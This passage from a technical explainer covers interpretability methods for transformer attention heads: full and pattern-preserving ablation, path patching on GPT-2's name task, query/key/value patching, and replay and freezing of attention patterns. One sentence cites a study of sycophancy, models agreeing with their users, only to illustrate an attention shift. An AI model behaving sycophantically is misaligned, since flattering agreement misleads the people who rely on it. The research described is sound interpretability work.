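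The virtual heads had only a small marginal effect. When Elhage and colleagues divided the single-head paths by layer, those through the second layer looked the most important. They concluded that anyone studying this model should concentrate on the direct path and individual heads. They thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

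These results concern composition through values alone, as Elhage and colleagues emphasize. The second-layer heads in this model include induction heads, which rely on a first-layer head for their keys, and the recorded patterns already include that head's effect. The layers should therefore be compared with some care, because a first-layer head's influence on where an induction head attends is counted in the second layer's attention weights and not among the first-layer paths. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate composition through queries or keys.

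### Two ways to remove a head

Olsson and colleagues applied the same idea to removing single heads. In a full ablation, the experimenter sets one head's output to zero and lets everything after it compute as usual, including the attention patterns. A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. The first records all the patterns without intervention, and the second sets the head's output to zero while fixing every pattern at its recorded value.

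In an attention-only model, a pattern-preserving ablation subtracts from the logits every term whose path includes the ablated head. In the two-head example, ablating P removes the terms "P alone" and "P, then I" and leaves "I alone" unchanged. A full ablation of P removes the same two terms and also changes the attention weights in "I alone".

Olsson and colleagues based their results on ablation with frozen patterns. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it cannot contribute to this difference, and in a model without MLPs everything else comes from attention heads. Because the relationship is nearly linear, they call this ablation "a principled way to measure their contribution".

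Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in small models with one to six layers of 12 heads, with and without MLPs. They tested each ablation on 10,000 examples at many points in training. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, and ablating most of the other heads seemed to increase it. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from context or by ordinary means, so a model that has lost the ordinary means benefits more from context. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the size of the model.

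Write $E_{\text{full}}$ and $E_{\text{frozen}}$ for the damage that the two ablations do to a chosen measure, such as the logit difference. Then

$$\text{pattern share} = \frac{E_{\text{full}} - E_{\text{frozen}}}{E_{\text{full}}}$$

If a full ablation lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and a pattern-preserving one lowers it by 0.5, the pattern share under this procedure is 75%. The difference of 1.5 is the additional effect of letting later patterns change once the head's output is gone. The share does not measure the contribution of the ablated head's own pattern, which is irrelevant in both ablations. Scherlis examined that contribution separately, in a substitution experiment that gave a head an idealized pattern.

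The share can also be negative. If some later heads respond to the loss by attending to another token that supplies the same information, a full ablation might do damage of 0.6 where a pattern-preserving one does 1.0, for a share of −67%. A share near zero is therefore ambiguous, since some later heads may increase the damage while others reduce it.

### A head that matters only through keys

Induction heads are the standard case in which the two ablations disagree. In a text of the form "A B … A", the induction head I attends to B because its key at B encodes that the previous token was A. A previous-token head P in an earlier layer supplies that information.

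Suppose head I can attend to ten tokens, and P's output raises B's score from 0 to 4 while the other nine scores are 0. The softmax gives B a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 9)$, or about 0.86. If attending only to B would add 5 to B's logit and attending to any other token would add nothing, head I adds about 4.3. Assume also that P's output has no direct effect on the logits and that head I's value matrix ignores it.

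Without P, all ten scores are zero, B's weight falls to 0.1, and I adds only 0.5. The two ablations reduce B's logit by these amounts:

| Ablated head | Patterns recomputed | Patterns frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **P (previous token)** | 3.8 | 0 |
| **I (induction)** | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Ablating P has no effect when patterns are frozen, because I still puts 86% of its attention on B under the recorded pattern. The pattern share for P is therefore 100%. Ablating I has the same effect with frozen and recomputed patterns, because there is no later head whose pattern could change.

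Freezing the patterns also has an advantage here, because the frozen column adds up to 4.3, exactly what the two heads contribute to the logit. The recomputed column adds up to 8.1 because removing either head destroys nearly the same contribution. Freezing is therefore the better choice for dividing a logit among the heads that contribute to it, while recomputing is better for finding out what would happen if P were missing.

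The finding about in-context learning is consistent with this. Induction heads can write almost all of the useful output while depending entirely on previous-token heads to attend to the right token, and a pattern-preserving ablation would not reveal that dependence.

Olsson and colleagues have other evidence for it, from models that they trained with a modified key. In these models each head mixes the key at a token with the key at the token before:

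$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trained number specific to each head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. A one-layer model normally develops little in-context learning, because an induction head needs information from an earlier head. With the modified key, one-layer models did develop it, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual. Shifting the keys can therefore replace the previous-token head, which does not need to contribute to the values. The experiment shows what a model can learn, but it does not measure how much a particular trained model relies on the key route.

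GPT-2 seems to have a different arrangement, in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head uses these positions in its query to attend one position later. A pattern-preserving ablation of the earlier head would miss its contribution here too.

### What the linearity argument requires

Setting normalization aside, the logits of an attention-only model with frozen patterns are a sum of separate contributions, but this doesn't hold for a model with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues give two examples of how ablation can mislead when MLPs are present. Zeroing a head might shift the input to some neurons enough to stop them working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role in the behavior. Or an MLP might use the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with one, so ablating either head alone doesn't show how much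 the pair matters. Freezing the attention patterns doesn't prevent either problem.

For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations only suggestive evidence about the main source of in-context learning in models with MLPs. The results for those models were also less regular. In the four-layer model, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads, and in the six-layer model, one induction head had the opposite of the expected effect on in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained, so it is unclear whether MLPs are the cause.

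The comparison between the two ablations remains meaningful in models with MLPs. Freezing the patterns blocks every route that ends in a later query or key, including routes through an MLP, so $E_{\text{full}} - E_{\text{frozen}}$ is still the effect of letting those patterns change. However, $E_{\text{frozen}}$ is no longer one head's portion of a sum.

Normalization can hide a head's contribution even in a model without MLPs. In an extreme case, the final residual stream is the sum of two identical vectors from two heads. Removing one vector halves the stream's length, but normalization scales it back up, so the logits stay the same. Each head looks useless, although the model has no other source of information. Olsson and colleagues warn that normalization can mask heads with similar functions in this way. Freezing the scaling factor along with the patterns avoids the problem.

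The choice of measure also matters, because loss is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the correct token's logit, and the only other token has a logit of zero. Removing one head raises the loss from about 0.002 to 0.049, and removing both raises it to 0.693. The joint effect is more than seven times the sum of the separate effects, even though the heads' contributions to the logit are additive. Similarly, in Elhage and colleagues' path measurements, the drop in loss credited to virtual heads depends on the shorter paths having been added first.

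### Agreement in a study of human reading

The two ablations sometimes give similar results. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) investigated why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. Readers tend to slow down at words to which a model assigns low probability. Aoyama and Wilcox measured how much adding the model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of each word's probability, improves a regression that predicts reading times. They suspected that specialized heads, such as induction heads, caused the decline.

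To test this, they removed heads one at a time and checked whether predictions of reading times improved. They used small models based on GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, at five points in training, with four sets of reading data. In Pythia-70M after 2 billion tokens of training, removing the heads that behaved most like induction heads tended to improve the fit to one dataset, but results across all models and datasets were mixed. Their main experiments kept the other heads' original patterns, but they also tried full ablation and report that the two methods "yield similar results".

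The agreement makes it unlikely that freezing the patterns produced their conclusions. It is much weaker evidence that heads have little influence on later patterns. The architecture guarantees some of the agreement, because the two ablations are identical for any head in the last layer. The last layer contains every head in a one-layer model, half the heads in a two-layer model, and 8 of the 48 heads in Pythia-70M.

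The measure is also coarse for this purpose. It summarizes the fit over a whole collection of texts, whereas a previous-token head may matter mostly where a phrase recurs. If an ablation scales all surprisals by the same factor, the regression can compensate by changing its coefficient. Aoyama and Wilcox then looked for correlations across heads between the type of head and the effect of removing it. A large discrepancy between the ablations in two or three heads could leave such a correlation almost unchanged. Finding out whether the ablations agree for a given head would require comparing them on text where that head is active.

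### Frozen patterns in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) have since extended the linear approach to models with MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, they train a substitute for a model's MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

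For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values in the original model. They also add correction terms, so that the substitute reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is the activation function of each feature. The input to a feature $t$ is then a sum over earlier features and other sources:

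$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, whether they stay at one token or pass through the OV circuits of attention heads. An attribution graph shows these effects, with features as nodes and the terms of the sum as edges.

The graphs have the same limitation as a pattern-preserving ablation: they include the information that heads move between tokens, but take as given where each head attends. In one example, an 18-layer model correctly completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, but "National" has almost no influence in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, but they cannot test this with the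 graph.

Freezing the attention patterns can hide the most important part of a computation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". With "red" in place of "yellow", it answered "No". Features at the word "banana" feed into both answers, but through different heads. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The model therefore distinguishes true statements from false ones partly through which heads attend. A graph that freezes the patterns and sums the effects of all heads doesn't show this.

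### Explaining the frozen patterns

Kamath and colleagues add the missing information in a separate step, which they call query–key attribution. They describe the residual stream at each token as a sum of features, found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations with a few active features at a time. If the stream at the query token is $\sum_a f_a u_a$ and the stream at the key token is $\sum_b g_b u_b$, the attention score is

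$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\; u_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, u_b$$

where the sums also include a bias and the part of the stream that the features fail to reconstruct. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so the researchers can list the pairs that contribute most to a score. *Copy Suppression* used a similar breakdown, with whole heads and MLPs in place of features.

This calculation explains a head's score. To find which heads are worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge of a graph. This would be impractical in the original graphs, where an edge can span many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. They therefore put features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. However, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer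 linear in these graphs.

In the banana example, pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores of heads that detect a match and lowered those of heads that detect a clash. Pairs of "red" and "banana" features did the opposite. Kamath and colleagues then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on only the query side of these heads. This changed where the heads attended and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The intervention did not alter the values at these heads, so it is good evidence that their attention patterns control the answer.

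The attributions explain scores, but a token can also gain attention because another token's score falls. Kamath and colleagues can see features that lower a score, but they must pick out the important ones by hand.

They also returned to induction, with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". In the earlier kind of graph, this came from a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but the graph didn't show why the model had attended there. The new method showed that some heads first move information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. Later heads attend to "Sally" partly because these features are in its keys.

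Kamath and colleagues tested the role of the keys by removing the features only from the keys, in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate by starting to attend to it. If so, freezing patterns makes an intervention look more powerful than it would be if the model recomputed them. For the previous-token head, however, freezing patterns hides the head's effect entirely.

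## Telling the query, key and value inputs apart

A pattern-only patch can show that a head's attention pattern matters, but not whether the query or the keys changed it, or which earlier head was responsible. To find out, an experimenter can patch one input at a time. The best-known example comes from the task for which Wang and colleagues developed path patching, in which GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that was not repeated.

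Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. For the source prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones. This keeps the grammar of each sentence but removes the repetition, so nothing in the source run indicates which name to choose.

### What steers the name-copying heads

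Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) pushed the output toward the correct name, and their attention from the last token to that name averaged 0.59.

Wang and colleagues calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These "name mover" heads therefore copy whichever name they attend to, "John" as readily as "Mary", so their preference for "Mary" must come from their attention pattern.

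By process of elimination, Wang and colleagues chose to patch the query at the last token. The values seemed to contain little more than the names themselves. The keys at the first "John" and at "Mary" were unlikely to help, because GPT-2 computes them before it reads the second "John", so they can't reflect which name will be repeated.

Patching the paths from four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, into the name movers' queries significantly lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and toward the first "John". Because the patch changed only the name movers' queries, it could affect their output only by changing where they attended. Wang and colleagues call the four "S-inhibition" heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, John.

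A further experiment measured what information the four heads supply. One part is the identity of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal. The other is the position of its first occurrence, the position signal. They built source sentences that change the two separately. Swapping the first two names, for example, changes where "John" first occurs but leaves "John" as the repeated name. They then replaced the complete outputs of the four heads, with these average logit differences:

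| Token signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| **Original name** | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| **Unrelated name** | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| **Other name in the sentence** | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name. Inverting only the token signal halved the logit difference, and inverting both nearly reversed it. Wang and colleagues approximated all six results as $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when inverted, and the token signal is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. The average error of the approximation was 7% of the original logit difference.

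These numbers come from replacing whole outputs, so they may include effects that bypass the name movers' queries. Still, the two signals accounted for the full average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John", which suggests that most of the effect goes through attention.

### Back through values and keys

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, yet they supply the position of the first one. Some earlier head must already have brought that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues traced it by patching paths into the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads, and then of the heads that feed them:

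| Receiving heads | Input with the largest effect | Heads that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Name movers** | Query at the last token | S-inhibition heads |
| **S-inhibition heads** | Value at the second "John" | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads |
| **Induction heads** | Key at the token after the first "John" | Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |

The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and the induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John". The position of the first "John" therefore determines both patterns. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from sentences where that position was different, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

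Path patching into the queries of the induction heads had no significant effect. Olsson and colleagues had described induction in GPT-2 that works through queries, but on this task the heads seem to rely on the keys instead.

Position information affects the keys of one head, the values of the next and the queries of a third. Whether the task as a whole depends on attention patterns or on values has no single answer, because the content that an S-inhibition head moves through its values then causes a name mover to attend to "Mary". Any report of a pattern share therefore has to name the heads at which it was measured.

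One head can also have opposite effects on two inputs of the same receiver. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the values of the S-inhibition heads but hurt it through those heads' keys. Patching the receiving heads as a whole would show only the net effect. Three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help through the keys. Wang and colleagues suspect that these three heads amplify the position signal, but did not test this.

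### Whole patterns and whole values

Path patching shows which earlier head matters to a given query, key or value input of a later head. Pattern-only and value-only patches show whether a head's attention pattern or its values matter, regardless of where the change came from. Nanda ran both on the same task in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for TransformerLens, a software library that records and edits a model's activations.

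The notebook uses eight sentences, in pairs such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". The correct and incorrect names are swapped within each pair, so the average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. For each of the model's 144 heads, Nanda inserted activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of this gap the patch closed.

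The heads fell into three groups by depth. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, which detect the repetition, mattered through their attention patterns, and the S-inhibition heads through their values. In the late layers, the pattern mattered for name mover 9.9 and for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to the correct name but lower its score. These results match the inputs that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. For each head, the effects of patching the pattern and the values separately added up to approximately the effect of patching its whole output.

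The choice of prompts explains much of this. The sentences in a pair are identical until the second clause, and GPT-2's tokens can't attend to later ones, so every value at the first "John" and at "Mary" is the same in both runs. A name mover head that reads from these tokens can change its output only by changing its attention weights. An S-inhibition head attends to the repeated name in both runs, so its attention pattern changes little, but the value at that position changes with the name.

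The near-additivity has the same cause. These prompts mostly change weights and values at different tokens, so the cross term is small.

With the source prompts of Wang and colleagues, value-only patches would have a large effect. An unrelated name would replace "Mary", and a name mover with its base-run pattern would copy that name instead. The high importance of patterns in the late heads is therefore a result about prompts that swap only the repeated name, which show how the model chooses between two names without changing which names it can copy.

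The notebook is a quick exploration, and Nanda describes its approach as less rigorous than the original study's. Eight sentences were enough to find the main groups, but the search missed the name movers' backup heads.

### Giving each input its own answer

On the name task, every successful patch moves the model toward or away from the same name. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses a design in which different inputs lead to different answers, so the answer shows what the patch transferred. The paper mainly studies Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 36 layers of 32 heads each.

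The model sees a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The base and source runs have different images and ask about different shapes. Suppose that the base run asks for the star and the source run asks for the heart, with these images:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base image** | Star, A | Heart, B | Circle, C | Square, D |
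| **Source image** | Circle, E | Square, F | Heart, G | Star, H |

Without a patch, the base run gives A. If a patch transfers only the request, the model should find the heart in the base image and answer B. If it transfers only the layout, the model should go to panel 4, where the star is in the source image, and answer D. If it transfers both, the model should go to panel 3 and answer C. These answers are all letters from the base image, whereas copying the source run's answer would give G.

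The experimenters apply three kinds of patch to chosen heads while the model processes one token:

- A query patch replaces the head's query with the one from the source run.
- A key patch recomputes the head's attention scores for the image, using the base run's query and the source run's keys. The values stay the same.
- A value patch keeps the base run's attention weights and replaces the values at a chosen set of tokens.

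To choose the heads, the experimenters ranked all 1,152 on 200 pairs of runs and used another 100 pairs to decide how many to patch. They tested the selection on 500 further pairs. They patched first at the word that names the shape, and then at the colon in "Answer:", the token from which the model predicts the letter. The last two columns give the expected answer in the example above and how often the corresponding answer occurred:

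| Token and patched input | Heads | Expected answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape word:** queries | 8 | B | 81.0% |
| **Shape word:** image keys | 8 | D | 83.1% |
| **Shape word:** queries and image keys | 10 | C | 95.0% |
| **Shape word:** image values | 16 | A (no change) | 95.4% |
| **Colon:** values from earlier text | 16 | C | 87.5% |
| **Colon:** queries | 32 | C | 74.0% |
| **Colon:** image values | 32 | E | 93.7% |

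At the shape word, a group of "binding" heads works out which panel to use by comparing the requested shape, which is in the queries, with the layout of the image, which is in the keys. "Relay" heads then move the panel's location to the colon through their values. There it enters the queries of "gaze" heads, which attend to the chosen panel and retrieve the letter through their values. As on the name task, the information one head moves through its values helps determine where the next head attends.

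Patching the binding heads' outputs moves the answer to the source run's panel in 85.9% of cases, so these heads must write something useful. Patching their image values has no effect because the information they take from a panel is its location. The patch leaves their attention on the base run's panel, panel 1, which is in the same place in both images. A failed value patch therefore means that the relevant content was the same in both runs, not that the head's OV circuit is inactive.

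The query patch has a different weakness, which is that the queries sometimes seem to contain the chosen panel as well as the request. Patching the eight query heads produced C instead of B in 8.1% of cases. Some binding heads come after others, so the source run's queries can already include the result of an earlier search through the source image. This contamination disappeared when the experimenters ranked heads by how much their queries transferred the request and not the location, but it then took 128 heads to transfer the request reliably, in 94.5% of cases.

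To test whether the location acts through the gaze heads' queries, the experimenters patched the binding heads' outputs but held the gaze heads' queries at their base-run values. This restored the original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the new location took effect in 86.5% of cases. This experiment is better evidence for the connection than two separate patches would be, because it blocks one specific route for a change that is known to work.

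The key patch also showed how the model keeps its place in a list. In this version, the model has to list the letters inside every matching shape across six panels. The experimenters took a run in which the model had already given two letters. At the second letter, they replaced the binding heads' keys with keys from an image where that letter was one panel further right. In 84.2% of cases the model skipped a panel and continued from the new position. The heads' queries had not changed, so the heads were matching the written letter against the image keys.

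The binding, relay and gaze heads appear in models of every size from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and those found in the 8-billion-parameter model also work for requests about colors and objects. The gaze heads are more specialized. When the panels contained three-letter words, patching the gaze heads' queries still moved the answer to the expected word in 74.8% of cases, but patching their image values transferred the source image's word in only 1.4%. Other heads must supply most of the word, and because the query patch still redirects the answer, they probably respond to the change in the gaze heads' output. Four of the 32 gaze heads are also binding heads, so they may write a location that later heads use. If so, part of the query patch's effect comes from attention patterns that it did not directly change.

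### Rules, facts and the position of the change

*A Implies B* (2024) separates the same three inputs in models that solve short logic problems. A typical prompt states the rules "A or B implies C. D implies E", the facts "A is true. B is false. D is true", and asks for the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here A. The study measures the choice of this first letter in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and, in less detail, Gemma-2-27B. It scores each patch from 0 to 1, where 0 means no change and 1 means the patch reproduces the logit difference of the source run.

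Changing the question from C to E makes D the correct first letter. With this pair of prompts, four kinds of heads had large effects in Gemma-2-9B:

- Rule-locating heads mattered through their queries. At the variable in the question, head 19.11 places over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the relevant rule.
- Rule-moving heads mattered through their values. Head 23.6 attends to the question's variable from the last token whichever variable it is, and collects what the rule-locating heads have written there.
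- Fact-processing heads mattered through their queries. About 60% of head 26.12's attention goes to the relevant fact.
- Decision heads also mattered through their queries. Head 30.9 gives about 80% of its attention to the correct answer letter.

These percentages exclude attention to the worked examples. A circuit of 13 such heads retained 94% of the model's logit difference when the experimenters replaced all other heads' outputs with those from the source run.

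Patching the keys had almost no effect in this experiment, but it couldn't have had any effect at the rules or facts. The rules and facts come before the question, so their keys are identical in both runs. To test the keys, the experimenters had to change something earlier in the prompt.

One pair of prompts swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. Patching the keys should then mislead a rule-locating head, because it will attend to the relevant rule's position in the source prompt, where the original prompt has the other rule. In Gemma-2-9B, patching the keys of rule-locating heads lowered the logit difference most. Rule-locating heads also stood out in Mistral-7B, where the measure was the increase in loss on the correct letter. The test is useful because the effect comes from a mismatch between the patched keys and the other activations. Patching every activation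 would restore a consistent source run and give the right answer.

Another pair reversed the truth values of A and B. In Mistral-7B, patching one set of keys in the facts, used by fact-processing heads in layer 16, scored about 0.34, well above any other set. Patching values there had little effect. At the last token, only queries mattered, and the query of decision head 19.8 scored about 0.28. The truth values therefore seem to affect which fact the fact-processing heads read, and the output of those heads then affects where the decision heads attend. The weak result for values would make sense if the fact-processing heads copy a variable's name, which is the same in both runs, rather than its truth value.

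Scores of 0.34 and 0.28 leave much of the effect unexplained, although each patch was small and other heads do similar work. The three pairs of prompts also show that an input can look unimportant simply because the change came too late in the text to affect it.

### Heads that share keys and values

Every head in GPT-2 small has its own keys and values. Most of the newer models here use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, to reduce the data a model must store while generating text. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B have 32 heads but only eight sets per layer, so four heads share each set. In Gemma-2-9B, two heads share each set.

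For head $a$ in group $g$, the attention score is

$$s_{ij}^{(a)} = \frac{q_i^{(a)} \cdot k_j^{(g)}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Replacing $q_i^{(a)}$ affects one head, but replacing $k_j^{(g)}$ affects the scores of every head in the group, and replacing a shared value affects the weighted sum that each of those heads computes.

The effects of patching a shared key can even cancel across heads. Suppose two heads share keys and each divides its attention equally between two tokens. For each head, attending only to the first token would add 3 to the logit difference, and attending only to the second would add nothing, so each contributes 1.5. Patching in a new key at the first token raises that token's attention score by 2 for one head and lowers it by 2 for the other, because their queries point in opposite directions. The first head's contribution rises to 2.64 and the second's falls to 0.36. The total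 is still 3, so the patch appears to have no effect even though it changes each head's contribution substantially.

*A Implies B* illustrates the more common problem of deciding which head a result belongs to. In Gemma-2-9B, heads 23.12 and 23.13 share keys, and patching those keys had a strong effect both when the rules changed places and when the truth values changed. The paper attributes the first result to 23.12 and the second to 23.13. This is plausible, since 23.12 attends to the relevant rule and 23.13 often attends to the correct fact, but the key patches alone can't distinguish the two heads. In layer 25, the paper attributes an effect to head 6, although it had classified head 7, which uses the same keys, as the fact-processing head.

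The solution is to change only the chosen head's scores or output and leave the stored keys and values unchanged, as the key and value patches in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* do. One head then uses different keys from the rest of its group, which never happens when the model runs normally. This is acceptable for finding out what a single head does, and any patch that mixes two runs has a similar drawback.

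Patching a whole group can still be useful because it can reveal redundancy among heads. In Mistral-7B, patching the outputs of heads 9.25 and 9.26 one at a time had little effect, but patching all four heads in their group had a large effect. *A Implies B* suggests that heads in a group may do similar work, so the unpatched ones can preserve the original answer. The paper added both heads to the circuit after checking their attention patterns. After a group patch, single-head patches are still needed to divide the effect among the heads.

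### Keys and values swapped together

Some experiments deliberately patch the keys and values at the same time. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives the number $N$, the base $B$ and the position $D$ of the digit, counted from the right starting at zero. For example, 255 in base 16 has two digits, both worth 15, so the answer is 15 for positions 0 and 1, and 00 for position 2. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that were not in the training data.

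The answer is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$, so a model might first calculate the quotient $N/B^D$. Darade and Thorat recovered this quotient from the residual stream at the token for $D$ with a linear readout, which explained 96% of its variance. They wanted to know whether the model passes it from there to the tokens where it writes the answer.

To test this, they replaced the keys and values that the answer tokens read from the $D$ token with those from another prompt (the source prompt) at every layer. They left the residual stream at the $D$ token unchanged. If the answer tokens relied on the quotient, a source prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the source prompt had a different $D$, the models gave its answer in 99.84% of cases. This route therefore carries the digit's position, and the quotient found by the readout has no visible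 effect on the answer through it.

This is strong evidence about what information takes the route, but it doesn't show whether the information acts through attention patterns or values. Suppose that a head at an answer token gives weight $\alpha$ to the $D$ token, whose value is $v$. Let $m$ be the weighted average of the values at all other tokens. The head's mixture is then $\alpha v + (1-\alpha)m$. A new key at the $D$ token changes $\alpha$, but the other tokens keep their relative weights, so $m$ stays the same. Replacing the key and the value together changes the mixture by

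$$\underbrace{(\alpha' - \alpha)(v - m)}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{\alpha\,(v' - v)}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{(\alpha' - \alpha)(v' - v)}_{\text{cross term}}$$

Changing only the values can have the same effect on a head's contribution to the logit difference as changing only the attention pattern. In the following examples, values are in units of logit difference. If the head always gives the $D$ token half its attention, the other tokens contribute nothing and the $D$ token's value goes from 4 to −4, the head's contribution goes from 2 to −2. The contribution also goes from 2 to −2 if the $D$ token's value stays at 4, the other tokens' values average −4 and the weight on the $D$ token falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

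The results for $N$ and $B$ are more informative in this respect. When swapping the keys and values together leaves every answer unchanged, neither is likely to carry information that matters, unless their effects cancel. The positive result for $D$ could come from the keys, the values or both.

Darade and Thorat also blocked attention from the answer tokens to the $D$ token at all layers, which reduced accuracy to 32%. This result is also inconclusive, because blocking attention removes the value along with the attention weight.

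Swapping the keys alone and then the values alone would separate their effects. Layer 1 is the simplest place to try this. Swapping both together there was enough to produce the source prompt's answer in 68% of cases on average, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three models. Swapping only the values over several layers would also change the answer tokens' queries in later layers, which would change the attention patterns unless the experimenter held them fixed.

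## Copying patterns in and holding patterns fixed

Swapping queries, keys and values between prompts shows which inputs a head uses. Researchers often start with a change in an early layer that alters the model's answer, and want to know whether it does so by changing where later heads attend. Looking at the later attention patterns is not enough to tell. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users), describes a head in layer 26 whose attention shifted more than any other head's, but removing it barely changed the model's outputs.

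### Replay and freezing

Two experiments together test whether an upstream change acts through the attention patterns of chosen later heads. Replay copies only the changed patterns into a run without the upstream change. Freezing makes the upstream change but keeps those patterns fixed.

1. Run the base prompt and record the chosen heads' attention patterns and the model's answer.
2. Run it again with the upstream change, let everything after the change recompute, and record the new patterns and the new answer.
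3. For replay, run the base prompt without the upstream change, but give the chosen heads the patterns from step 2.
4. For freezing, make the upstream change again, but hold the chosen heads at their patterns from step 1.

The values always come from the current run, so replay patches only the attention patterns, but it takes them from another run of the same prompt, so the tokens always line up. Freezing here fixes the patterns of only the chosen heads and lets the patterns of all other heads change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that freezing the patterns of every head would separate all routes through attention weights from routes through values.

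Write $E$ for the full effect of the upstream change, $R$ for the effect of replay, and $F$ for the effect that remains under freezing. Then

$$\text{reproduced by replay} = \frac{R}{E}, \qquad \text{removed by freezing} = \frac{E - F}{E}$$

Replay tests whether the new patterns are sufficient to produce the effect while everything upstream stays as in the base run. Freezing tests whether they are necessary, meaning that the effect disappears if the patterns can't change. Both results apply only to the chosen heads and the tested prompts. The two fractions are equal when $R + F = E$, that is, when the patterns and the other routes contribute independently.

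If copying in the new patterns reproduces the effect, but holding the old patterns fixed doesn't remove it, then the new patterns can produce the effect, but so can something else. The upstream change might also alter where other heads attend, or the values that the chosen heads read.

If freezing succeeds and replay fails, the patterns are needed but don't work alone. For example, an upstream head might write the answer at a token and also make a later head attend to that token. Replay would then direct the later head to a token where the answer is missing. This is the AND case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, with an attention pattern as one of the two inputs. The opposite result, where replay succeeds and freezing fails, is their OR case. If both tests fail, either the change doesn't act through attention or the experimenter chose the wrong heads.

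The measure can also make the tests disagree. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and an upstream change lowers the logit difference by 6 through attention patterns and by another 6 through other routes. In logits, replay reproduces half of the effect and freezing removes half. The probability of the correct answer behaves differently, depending on where the logit difference starts:

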